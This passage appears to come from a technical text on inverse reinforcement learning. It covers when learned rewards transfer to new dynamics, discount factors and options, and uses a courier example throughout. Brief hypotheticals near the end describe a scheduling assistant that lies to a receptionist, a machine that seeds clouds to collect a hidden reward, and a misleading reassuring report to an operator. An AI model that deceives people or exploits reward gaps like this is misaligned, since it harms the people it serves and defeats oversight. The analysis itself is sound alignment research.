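The ranking theorem assumes that the machine faces the same dynamics as the demonstrator did. The ditch could be worth either 0 or −90 only because the odds on the muddy road stayed the same, and Skalse and Abate prove that their guarantee fails under any other dynamics. The dynamics include the machine's own abilities as well as the roads, so a delivery robot that skids more often than the courier's van is already in a different environment.

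The discount factor must also stay the same, and a failure here is easy to overlook because nothing in the world has to change. Suppose the learner finds the courier's reward shaped by a potential of 100 at the door and 0 elsewhere. A delivery by the shortcut then earns 60, a delivery by the main road earns 56, and each return from the door earns −100. At a discount factor of 0.5, a round trip by the shortcut is worth 54 − 45 = 9, as before. An engineer who wants a more farsighted machine then raises the factor to 0.9. The same trip is now worth 54 − 81 = −27, and one by the main road is worth −34, so the machine stays parked, even though the shortcut is best under the courier's own reward at either factor.

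The ranking survives one kind of error in the behavior model, a wrong value for β. If the observer believes that β is two thirds when it is really one third, every difference in value comes out half as large, which changes only the units. Skalse and Abate prove that the ranking survives even if β depends on the true reward, as it would if people with more at stake took more care. But β must be the same in every state, so a courier who is alert in the morning and careless at night doesn't fit the model. Any departure from the model other than a wrong value for this constant can make part of the ranking wrong. Skalse and Abate call it unrealistic to assume that the model is exactly right.

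Even a perfect fit to the data doesn't show whether the noise consists of mistakes. It may instead reflect circumstances that only the courier can see, as in the economists' model that Rawat and Rust describe. If so, the courier made no mistakes in taking the road with the lower average reward 269 times in a thousand. Perhaps the load was fragile on those days. Under the distribution that economists assume for these circumstances, being free to respond to them is worth about 0.94 per choice to this courier, almost a third of the difference between the roads. A machine that always took the road with the higher average would lose that value and do worse than the courier it learned from. The theorem still holds, but only for ranking policies by the part of the reward that the observer can see.

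The last condition is that the data show every action. A noisy demonstrator takes every action eventually, but the worse an action is, the longer the observer waits to learn how bad it is, and the wait can be very long. With a β of one third, the courier would choose a road worth 30 less than the shortcut about once for every 22,000 trips by the shortcut, and a road worth 60 less about once for every 485 million. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds the same difficulty in games between noisy players, where the bound on the error in the reward grows with the inverse of the rarest action's probability, and that inverse can be exponentially large. The paper therefore aims for a reward that leads to roughly the same play instead of the exact reward.

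This narrower view is reasonable for imitation. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study entropy-maximizing learners whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. If some weights reproduce the demonstrator's behavior exactly, the gap between the learner's behavior and the demonstrator's shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, even if those demonstrations don't cover every state evenly. The error in the weights shrinks equally fast, but only under a measure that largely ignores errors with little effect on behavior.

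Some parts of the reward remain undetermined however long the observer watches. In a finite environment, a noisy demonstrator never takes only the steps that the dynamics rule out, and the rewards for those steps can't affect anything while the dynamics stay the same. With continuous choices, the rewards for some possible steps can be undetermined too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behavior then determines the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on events to which the demonstrator's behavior gives probability zero. Suppose the courier can turn the steering wheel to any angle. The probability of any exact angle is zero, so a reward could add a bonus of a million for turning it exactly 12 degrees without changing what the courier does. Watching other couriers wouldn't help, because all demonstrators of this kind give probability zero to the same events, whatever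 their rewards.

The bonus is harmless as long as the machine's steering has some noise, as the courier's does. A machine that steers without noise and looks for the single best angle will turn the wheel exactly 12 degrees. Engineers seldom learn rewards that could contain such an isolated spike, since they usually restrict the search to smooth functions or sums of a few features. In a continuous environment, a machine that acts without noise is therefore safe partly because of that restriction, which comes from the engineers rather than the demonstrations.

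## The view that deployment always changes the setting

People rarely learn a reward to use it in the same setting where they learned it. A machine that only has to do what the courier does, on the same roads, can copy the courier's choices, but the reward becomes useful when the roads change. Cao and colleagues trace this motivation to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in past behavior are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people adapt their decisions to the policy. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the more everyday example of engineers who record drivers on a closed test track and then want a car that can handle city streets.

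If learned rewards are meant for use in new settings, a guarantee restricted to the original setting covers little more than imitating the demonstrator and correcting their mistakes. A machine whose abilities differ from the demonstrator's is also in a new setting as soon as it is deployed, before its own optimization has changed anything. For example, a delivery drone that learned from a courier can hover at the customer's door, while the courier's van always had to drive off.

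Even a machine that differs from the courier only in speed is in a new setting. Suppose a self-driving van discounts at the same hourly rate as the courier but covers each leg of the trip in half the time. Its discount factor for each leg is then the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, instead of 0.5. If it had learned the reward with the hidden potential of 100 at the door, it would never leave the depot.

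### Four theorems and two examples

Skalse and Abate prove four theorems about using a learned reward in another setting. Theorem 52 applies to every behavior model that hides successor redistribution, including all three standard ones. For these models, if the new dynamics differ from the old in even a single state, then some rewards that produce the same data have different optimal policies under the new dynamics.

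Theorem 53 measures the disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where a reward and its negative are 1 apart. It shows that every group of indistinguishable rewards contains pairs whose distance under the new dynamics is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Theorems 54 and 55 establish the same two results for a change of discount factor, under any model that hides potential shaping. They require only that different actions have different consequences in at least one state. Otherwise the agent could never trade a smaller reward now for a larger one later, and the discount factor would not matter.

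These theorems apply to changes of any size. Skalse and Abate grant that this may be surprising, since one would expect a reward learned under almost the same dynamics to be almost right. They give two examples to explain it.

The first is a grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, but it can slip. If it tries to move right, it lands on the square to the right, upper right or lower right, each with probability one third, and the other moves slip in the same way. The following two rewards depend on where the agent lands and have the property that Skalse and Abate describe.

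| Where the agent lands | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Upper right or lower right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or straight down | 0 | 0 |
| Upper left or lower left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to move right earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 on average under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Trying to move left earns −1 under both. Moving up or down earns 0 under both, because the diagonals cancel. Agents with these two rewards therefore behave identically, however long anyone watches them. Once the floor dries, every move goes exactly where the agent intends, so moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. If the first reward is the correct one, a machine that learned the second will go left forever.

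The example involves a drastic change, from slipping two times in three to never slipping. If the floor dries only a little, this pair of rewards does no harm. When the agent slips with probability p, moving right has an average reward of 3p − 1 under the second reward, which is still 0.8 at p = 0.6 and becomes negative only below one third. But other pairs can cause harm after a much smaller change. Suppose the second reward gives 1 − 2k for landing on the right and 1 + k for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. The average for moving right is then 1 − k(2 − 3p), which is still 1 on the original floor. With k = 100, the reward is −199 for landing on the right and 101 for landing on a diagonal, and drying the floor from p = 2/3 to p = 0.66 changes the average from 1 to −1. The smaller the change in the dynamics, the larger the hidden rewards must be to reverse a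 choice.

The second example concerns the discount factor. A traveler can go straight to a destination or stop at an inn on the way. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 5, while the inn route gives 0 on the first leg and 10 on the second. The inn route is worth 9 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 9.5 at 0.95, so it is better in both cases. Adding a potential of X = 100 at the inn changes the inn route's rewards to 90 on the first leg and −90 on the second. The route is still worth 90 − 81 = 9 at 0.9, but at 0.95 it is worth 90 − 85.5 = 4.5, so the direct route is better.

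Shaping of size X changes the value of the detour by (γ₁ − γ₂)X when the discount factor goes from γ₁ to γ₂. Here the change is −0.05 × 100 = −5. As with the grid, a smaller change in the discount factor requires a larger hidden reward to alter the traveler's choice. If the discount factor rises only to 0.91, X must exceed 410.

### Whether such rewards are realistic

The theorems show that each group contains rewards that transfer badly, but not that a learner would choose one. Hardly anybody would want a reward function that gives 101 for landing on a diagonal and −199 for landing next to it. One could therefore dismiss the results as worst cases.

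Skalse and Abate answer part of this objection. Their results hold for every true reward, however ordinary, because each one shares its group with some reward that leads to very different behavior after the change. Assuming that what people really want is ordinary therefore doesn't help on its own. A clever rule for choosing among the candidates doesn't help on its own either. If two rewards in a group are 1 apart, any reward the learner picks is at least 0.5 away from one of them, and the data can't rule out that one as the true reward.

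The two assumptions help when combined. If the true reward is probably simple, by some measure, and the learner also looks for a simple reward, then the learned reward will probably be close to the true one, provided that the data distinguish any two simple rewards that differ in ways that matter. Skalse and Abate describe this possibility but leave the detailed analysis to later work. It seems promising in the grid, since "go right" is a simpler aim than anything involving −199. For human values, it depends on whether a designer can say in advance what a plausible reward looks like, which is much of what the machine was supposed to learn.

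A more technical objection is that Theorems 52 and 53 need rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If a reward may depend only on the state and the action, it can't be redistributed across outcomes, and Skalse and Abate accept that the two theorems no longer apply. The two rewards for the grid become the same reward, which gives 1 for trying to move right, and a machine that learns this reward also moves right on the dry floor.

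However, the restriction helps only if the person's reward really does depend only on state and action. The courier's shortcut is worth 9 on average only while nine trips in ten succeed. After a week of rain, perhaps only half succeed, and the shortcut is then worth 5, less than the main road's 6. A reward that depends only on state and action still assigns it 9, so a machine with that reward keeps taking the shortcut. The restriction would be correct only for a courier who cared about which road to take and not about whether the parcel arrived, and people mostly care about outcomes.

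### What survives when outcomes drop out

Leaving outcomes out of the reward also does nothing about potential shaping. It only changes its form. Since the reward can no longer refer to the next state, the potential of that state enters as an average:

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next state under the old dynamics. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, restate this result for demonstrators who maximize entropy, and choose one reward from the family by a least-squares rule. They are explicit that the rule selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity.

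The courier example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an observer sets the value of being at the door to 10 and of being at the depot or in the ditch to 0. The reward that fits the courier's behavior is then −4.5 for taking the shortcut, −8 for the main road, −6 for staying parked, 10 for any action at the door and 0 for any action in the ditch. This reward ranks every policy correctly as long as every action at the door leads back to the depot.

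Suppose a drone is given this reward, and one of those actions makes it hover at the door. Hovering earns 10 at every step, which adds up to 20, while returning for another parcel is worth about 12. The drone therefore makes one delivery and stays at the door. By the courier's reward, this plan is worth about 9.2 instead of 12, and the loss would be far greater for a courier who cared more about the future. The 10 at the door was there to offset the loss of potential on the way back to the depot, which the drone avoids by not going back.

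Redistribution and shaping thus fail under different circumstances:

| Hidden change to the reward | New dynamics | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Successor redistribution | Can reverse choices | Harmless |
| Potential shaping of each outcome | Harmless | Can reverse choices |
| Potential shaping averaged over outcomes | Can reverse choices | Can reverse choices |

Redistribution depends on the old transition probabilities, and shaping of each outcome depends on the old discount factor. If rewards can depend only on states and actions, the first row of the table no longer applies, but the third row replaces the second.

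Restricting rewards further, so that they depend only on the state, can also remove the remaining ambiguity, except for an added constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) lists this as one of the two known ways to do so. The restriction suits a person who cares only about where things end up, but it can't express the courier's dislike of the toll, which depends on the road rather than the destination.

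### How much is lost after a modest change

Both of Skalse and Abate's examples suggest a compromise. Reversing a choice after a small change takes very large hidden rewards, so a learner that considers only rewards of limited size should be fairly safe if the change is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a result of this kind for rewards on states and actions and for demonstrators whose randomness takes a suitable form, such as maximum causal entropy. They show that a machine's loss under new dynamics is at most

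(2/η) · max{2ε/σ, D² sin²θ}.

ε measures how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the learned reward, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the demonstrator's randomness. D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers. The angle θ measures the change in the dynamics. The shapings that are undetectable under the old dynamics form a flat surface in the space of rewards, those undetectable under the new dynamics form another, and θ is the largest angle between the two surfaces.

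For small changes, the second term falls with the square of the change. With three states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.5, as in the courier's case, sin θ is no greater than the size of the change in the table of transition probabilities. If rain lowers the shortcut's success rate from 0.9 to 0.8, the size of the change is about 0.14, so sin²θ is at most 0.02. If the rate fell only to 0.85, sin²θ would be at most 0.005. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, the limit on sin θ would be 99 times as high, which is too high to be informative in either case because a sine never exceeds 1.

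The result does not contradict Theorem 53, because D limits the size of the rewards and Skalse and Abate do not. The guarantee is still inexact. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved earlier that, unless one restricts the class of rewards, a reward learned from one demonstrator can't transfer perfectly to every environment in a neighborhood of the original, however small. A small change in the environment can therefore always cause some loss, but bounding the rewards keeps that loss from being arbitrarily large.

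*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) gives an older bound of similar form, which limits the loss from reward transfer by the distance between the two dynamics. One term contains the square root of that distance, divided by (1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. Dividing by (1 − γ)³ makes the term 8 times larger when γ is 0.5 and a million times larger when γ is 0.99. For a farsighted machine, whose discount factor is close to 1, such a bound guarantees little unless the two settings are almost identical.

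Hao and colleagues allow the dynamics, the discount factor and the level of noise to change together. They propose estimating the reward on the test track and planning for the city jointly, and show that errors from the test track then affect the final plan less than if the analyst first estimated the reward and then planned as if the estimate were exact. Their guarantees apply after the analyst has picked one reward from the group, for instance by setting the average reward in each state under some reference policy, so they concern how well the car pursues that reward in the city. If the analyst picked the wrong reward, the car can satisfy the bound and still drive badly by the standards of the people who demonstrated.

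### Watching people in more than one setting

The main reply to Skalse and Abate's theorems is that they are valid but wrongly assume the observer sees only one setting. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds for optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state. *Representational* unidentifiability covers positive scaling, added constants and the constant reward, which no experiment in any environment can rule out. The rest is *experimental* unidentifiability, which remains only because the observer has not yet seen the agent in the right environments.

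Amin and Singh show how quickly an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states could remove the ambiguity in an agent's rewards. The experimenter first finds the best state through a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. A single experiment can include all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of contenders. A second tournament finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α, the experimenter finds the approximate point at which the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

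The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error on that scale. For a thousand states and an error of 0.01, it takes ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven more to locate all the others.

This would show how bad the ditch is. If the depot is worth 0, the door 10 and the ditch −90, the courier is indifferent between staying at the depot and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the ditch for good. If the ditch is instead worth 0, the courier prefers the gamble at any odds short of certain failure. But the experiment needs someone who can make the courier face that gamble for real, and Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that a learner could shape an agent's environment at will.

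They therefore also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy method picks the environment that is sure to exclude the largest volume of candidate rewards, however the agent behaves. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to exclude almost as much. They tested it on mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could move only the walls. The agent valued one square at 10, five squares at 1 and the rest at 0. Moving the walls reveals how long a detour the agent will take to reach one valued square rather than another, and so how their values compare. With a single maze, every combination of maze and settings they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

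When demonstrators are noisy, the observer in principle needs even less variety. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine such a demonstrator's reward up to a constant. The observer may also discover that the same reward did not guide behavior in both environments, because no reward fits both. However, Cao and colleagues warn that the inferred reward is stable under estimation errors only if the equations used to compute it are well conditioned.

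An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows how serious this warning is. An agent moves between two states and earns 1 for each step it takes from the second. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes, and in the second, they have a slight effect, of size β, in one of the states. For any β above zero, the pair of environments formally passes the test for determining the reward. Yet if β is small, the negative of the true reward fits both demonstrations almost perfectly, because the agent had so little control that its behavior hardly reflected what it wanted. In a third environment, where actions do control the next state, a machine with the reversed reward loses about 4.8, on a scale where earning 1 at every step forever is worth 10.

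The two environments must therefore differ enough, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour again measure the difference by an angle. If the angle is large, a reward that closely fits both demonstrators transfers to any dynamics. They tested this in a grid with one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then worked better in a south wind that neither demonstrator had faced.

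The guarantee is demanding, though. For entropy-maximizing demonstrators, the bound on the loss contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward, γ the discount factor and τ the weight on randomness. With R = 10, γ = 0.5 and τ = 3, this factor exceeds 600,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this is a worst case and that better constants may be possible.

More recent work reduces the number of demonstrations by choosing environments well. In Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses from a fixed list, picking the environment expected to most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In one test with mazes, it often picked mazes whose walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same. The learner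 needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that took the mazes in turn and used 100.

Villin and colleagues also tested learned rewards on 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen, which is the closest of these experiments to deployment. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, the worst loss was 0.18, compared with 0.15 for copying the demonstrator's choices from one environment. The reward learned in one setting therefore transferred slightly worse than the policy, contrary to Russell's early hope. Demonstrations spread over ten environments that differed from one another by similar amounts reduced the loss to about 0.03. When the ten were chosen more unevenly, the worst loss was 0.24 for the reward learned from a single environment, 0.20 for copying, and 0.13 for the best method using all ten.

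Their theory explains the remainder with a two-part bound on the loss in a new environment. The first part is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but affect behavior in none of the old ones. Reducing this second part requires a different set of environments, because more demonstrations in the old ones don't affect it.

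Deployment nearly always changes the setting, but the change is often tolerable when it is small and rewards are bounded. People also show what they want under varied conditions, in good weather and bad, with more money or less, and a self-driving car in a new city mostly faces choices that some driver has faced before. The strongest reason to think the change matters is that a machine may be able to do things no demonstrator could. All human behavior comes from agents with roughly human speed, strength and reach, so the features of the reward that bear on the machine's new options may have left no trace in anyone's behavior, in which case observing more people would not reveal them. The machine may still choose well if those features don't affect which of its decisions is best.

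## The view that only the decision-relevant part must be identified

A machine uses a reward to choose between options, so what it doesn't know about the reward does harm only if it leads to a worse choice. Those who hold this view start from the decisions the machine will face and ask whether all the rewards that fit the observed behavior lead to the same choices. The choices may well be the same even though the setting has changed and most of the reward is still unknown.

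To state the claim exactly, take a list of decisions, each with its own set of options. An option can be a single action or a whole policy. Write V(o; R) for the value of option o under reward R, and o_R for the best option under R. Behavior identifies the *task-relevant* part of the reward, within a tolerance ε, if

V(o_R′; R′) − V(o_R; R′) ≤ ε

for every decision on the list and every pair of rewards R and R′ in the feasible reward set. The left side is what a machine loses by optimizing R when R′ is the true reward. If the true reward is somewhere in the set, the machine can adopt any candidate and lose at most ε on each decision.

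### An extra option at the depot

Suppose two candidate rewards fit the record of a courier's partly random choices equally well. Under the mild one, a delivery is worth 10, the ditch 0 and the toll −4. Under the harsh one, a delivery is worth 20, the ditch −90 and the toll −14. Under both, the expected reward for a single trip is 9 for the shortcut, 6 for the main road and 0 for staying parked. A machine with these three options takes the shortcut whichever candidate it adopts, so it loses no reward even though the candidates differ by 90 on the ditch.

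Then a garage beside the depot starts renting out tire chains for 2 a trip, and a van with chains always gets through the mud.

| Option | Mild reward | Harsh reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 9 | 9 |
| Main road | 6 | 6 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut with chains | 8 | 18 |

A machine that adopts the mild reward refuses the chains, and it loses 9 on every trip if the harsh reward is the true one. A machine that adopts the harsh reward when the mild one is true loses 1. The courier's record doesn't determine whether the machine should take the chains.

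The machine still doesn't need to know the whole reward. Both candidates belong to a line of rewards that fit the record. If a delivery is worth d, the ditch must be worth 90 − 9d and the toll 6 − d. A trip with chains is worth d − 2, so the chains are worth using if d is more than 11. The machine only has to find out whether d is more than 11, which it can do by asking the courier one question.

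To calculate how much the question is worth, suppose only the mild and harsh rewards are possible, and the harsh one has probability p. Without asking, the machine can expect 9 from the plain shortcut or 8(1 − p) + 18p = 8 + 10p from the chains, and it takes whichever is higher. If it asks first and gets a true answer, it can expect 9(1 − p) + 18p = 9 + 9p. The question is therefore worth the smaller of 9p and 1 − p.

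At even odds, the question is worth 0.5. It is worth most, 0.9, when p is 10 percent and the machine's two options have equal expected value. If an interruption is a loss of 0.2 to the courier, asking is worthwhile for any p between about 2 and 80 percent. When p is 1 percent, the question is worth only 0.09 for a single trip, but the answer stays useful on later trips, so over a hundred trips it is worth 9 if we ignore discounting. Before the garage opened, the question was worth nothing at any p.

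The same reasoning applies to training data. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) examines which reward labels to collect when feedback is scarce, and evaluates each selection by how good the resulting policy is.

### Parts of a reward that cannot affect a decision

If we add 1,000 to the courier's reward for every step on which it rains, the new reward still fits the courier's behavior perfectly, because the choice of route doesn't affect the weather. Watching more couriers in other towns wouldn't help either. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to determine the reward, even up to a constant, if the environment contains a variable like the weather that changes regardless of what the agent does. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm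 has to accept market conditions it can't control.

But the bonus for rain is harmless for the same reason that the demonstrations don't reveal it. Rolland and colleagues therefore require only that every reward that fits the demonstrators' behavior in the old environments also lead to an optimal policy in a given new one, which is a lower standard than finding the reward. Their definition of "optimal" includes the demonstrators' preference for randomness.

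A rank test determines whether a new environment meets this standard. Some changes to the reward don't affect behavior in any of the old environments, and the number of independent changes of this kind can be calculated from the rank of a matrix built from the dynamics and discount factors. If adding the new environment to the matrix leaves that number the same, these changes don't affect behavior there either, so the learned reward transfers and demonstrations in the new environment would add no information about the reward. If the number falls, some reward that fits all the demonstrations leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

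Their most striking example is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of its decisions. The model has 400 states, and the observer sees one firm whose productivity shocks have a standard deviation of 0.02 and another with 0.04. The matrix has rank 552, but it would need rank 799 to determine the reward up to a constant. That leaves 2 × 400 − 552 = 248 independent ways to change the reward, including adding a constant, without affecting what either firm does. Yet none of these changes would affect what a firm does if the standard deviation were 0.6, fifteen times the higher of the two observed.

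In a grid with changing winds, four demonstrators with different wind patterns were enough for the learned reward to work under a new pattern, and adding a fifth didn't improve it. Two demonstrators in the same environment with different discount factors are also enough for the learned reward to work under any third discount factor, provided that some action commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent can take it before or after any of them with the same result. Moves on a grid satisfy this condition except at the edges, but the reward still transferred on the grid.

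All this assumes that the demonstrators maximize entropy and share one reward, and that the analyst knows the dynamics of every environment, including the new one. Ranks are also sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics. A failed test doesn't show how much the machine could lose, which could be very little.

Economists have a version of the same idea. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) extend it to changes in the set of choices. The tire chains are such a change, but the courier's response to them can't be identified because it depends on the undetermined d.

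### How much a person has to supply

When the unknown part of the reward affects the decision, someone has to supply it. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that performs a long series of tasks for one person. Each task has an explicit reward, such as one for completing a parallel parking maneuver. The person also has an unwritten background reward that applies to every task and, in this example, penalizes boxing in the neighboring cars. For each task, the machine proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best policy.

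The machine keeps a region of candidate rewards in the shape of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and acts on the candidate at its center. A surprise shows that the center was wrong about a particular comparison, so the machine can discard the half of the region that is wrong in the same way. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half and continues from the new center. Every surprise shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion, but candidates within ε/2 of the truth always survive, so the surprises must come to an end. If the background reward consists of d unknown numbers between −1 and 1, one for each state apart from a reference state, there are at most

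2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

surprises. With ε at 0.1, that is 101 for three unknown numbers, 1,064 for ten and over 14 million for a thousand. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a number of surprises proportional to d log(1/ε).

The bound holds for any series of tasks, even one an adversary picks to maximize surprises. It does not imply that the machine ever finds the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine copies the first demonstration, never surprises anyone again and learns nothing more, which is fine as long as it never faces a different task.

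This result is less reassuring than the mathematics makes it look, for two reasons. First, it limits how many surprises there are, but not how bad each one is. That matters little if the person reviews every proposal beforehand. But Amin and colleagues also analyze a more practical version, in which the machine acts and the person takes over from the state where it went wrong, and there a single surprise could be a disaster. Second, the person has to notice them. Amin and colleagues say that a shortfall the person fails to recognize arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. Soares's example of an operator who reads a reassuring report about a friend the machine has abandoned is a good reason to disagree.

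Checking a reward takes much less information than learning one. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest "driver's test" that separates robots that would act well by a person's reward from robots that wouldn't. They assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward of its own, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. For each state, they compare the features that follow from an action that is best under the person's reward with those that follow from a worse one. A robot passes if the best action scores strictly higher under the robot's weights in every comparison. Many of these comparisons are redundant, so the test can leave them out.

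Suppose the courier has the mild reward. A robot that prefers the shortcut to both the main road and staying parked will drive as the courier wants, regardless of how it values the ditch. A robot with the harsh reward passes a test of these two preferences, as it should. Once the garage opens, the test must also compare driving with chains to driving without them, and the robot with the harsh reward fails.

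In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal without walking into the water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions: whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water. In a driving simulation, the researchers first had to estimate the person's reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated person, one test classified every robot correctly using six of the 100 comparisons collected. A pilot with real people's answers reached only 72 percent accuracy.

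They also prove that two queries can verify a robot, within a tolerance, for every environment with the same states and the same reward. Amin and Singh's experimenter, who has to find the reward, needs more queries as the number of states grows. Verification takes fewer because checking a guess at a number takes only two comparisons, one just above it and one just below, whereas finding the number takes a search. But the tester must know the person's reward and be able to build any environment, and each query must return the robot's entire policy in the environment being tested. If the tester can only watch single actions, exact verification is impossible, because the robot may act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

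The same issue arises when a machine has to learn other people's rewards to anticipate what they will do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* considers a leader who commits to a plan and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger service planning patrols and a poacher. Under the paper's standard, *strategic identifiability*, a learned reward is good enough if a leader who plans with it does nearly as well as one who knows the follower's true reward.

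Watching poachers respond to one patrol plan forever may not achieve this. Suppose rangers are in the north half of the time. A poacher who values the northern game at 10 and an encounter with rangers at −10 expects 5 there. A second poacher, with values of 6 and −2, also expects 5, so the two behave identically under this plan. If the rangers move north for good, the north is worth 0 to the first poacher and 4 to the second. If the south is worth 2 to both, the first mostly leaves and the second mostly stays. The paper proves that in some games no amount of data from a fixed pair of policies guarantees a small loss.

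The remedy is to vary the patrols on purpose. After a warm-up phase, the paper's algorithm repeatedly picks the plan whose response should be most informative. The leader's loss then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, so halving the loss takes four times as many responses. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that could observe an equilibrium between rangers and poachers. The theory requires known features and a follower who responds to each plan on its own, but a poacher who realized that the rangers were experimenting might have reason to mislead them.

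### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much of the reward is relevant depends on what the machine is for. Paul Christiano's essay on Arbital, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, describes two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the machine learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilization we would want. At the narrow end, it learns the subgoals the person is currently pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment.

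A scheduling assistant has to learn which hours suit its user and how much the user dislikes waiting, but not how the user weighs their own welfare against that of future generations, which the user probably couldn't say. It is therefore a mistake to demand a fully identified reward for such a system.

In the tire chains example, the machine must determine whether a delivery is worth more than 11 when the rent is 2, and whether it is worth more than 14 when the rent is 5. To decide correctly at every possible rent, it must determine the exact value. Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this result: once no possible task could make a machine surprise the person again, its estimate of the background reward is correct to within ε. Task-relevant identification therefore requires less information than full identification only when the range of tasks is limited. In ambitious value learning,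 nearly everything is relevant, so the two are practically the same.

A narrow reward is also adequate only while the machine's options stay limited. Suppose the scheduling assistant can send email in its user's name. It might get an earlier appointment by falsely telling the receptionist that the matter is urgent. The learned reward may be entirely right about hours and waiting times, but it leaves out honesty because nobody thought a calendar program would need it.

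### Options that nobody listed

The main objection to this view is that nobody can list a general-purpose agent's future decisions in advance, because people want such agents to find ways of doing things that nobody had thought of. Rolland and colleagues' test requires the dynamics of the new environment, and Brown and colleagues' short tests cover only the options in the environments they were built for. The bonus for rain is harmless until a machine learns to seed clouds. With a reward of 1,000 for every rainy step, the machine would then have little reason to deliver parcels.

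One reply is to keep tasks bounded. A dispatcher can let the machine choose from only three routes, and check beforehand that the feasible rewards agree about those three. This works, and it probably describes most uses of learned rewards so far. But a machine that isn't allowed to consider the chains forgoes up to 9 a trip under the harsh reward. The restriction is also harder to enforce than it sounds, because limiting the machine's actions doesn't necessarily limit their consequences, as the example of the assistant with access to email shows.

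A less restrictive reply is to let the machine find new options but have it check whether the feasible rewards rank them differently before it uses them. The machine compares its planned option with an alternative and looks for the feasible reward under which the plan loses most. If rewards are weighted sums of features and the data constrain the weights through linear inequalities, this search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of features. With the two candidates above, driving without chains could lose 9, so the machine asks. New options don't always make the ambiguity worse. If the garage lent out the chains for free, using them would be best under both candidates, and the machine would have no need to ask.

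Repeated IRL gives this reply some support, because its limit on surprises requires no list of tasks. The tasks can be as strange as an adversary can make them. What must be fixed in advance is the set of things the reward can depend on: the states or, in a variant that Amin and colleagues also cover, the features. I would put the objection differently for that reason. It isn't fatal that nobody can list a machine's future decisions, provided somebody can list what matters in them and the person can judge an unfamiliar option when the machine asks about it. (Whether the machine has reason to ask, and to accept the answer, is a separate matter.)

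Neither condition is easy to meet for a very capable agent. A person may be unable to judge a plan unlike any they have seen. The check for disagreement compares only the candidate rewards the machine already has. Suppose a delivery drone can fly at three in the morning, and none of its candidate rewards includes a feature for noise. All the candidates then assign high values to night flights, so the check finds no disagreement and the drone doesn't ask.

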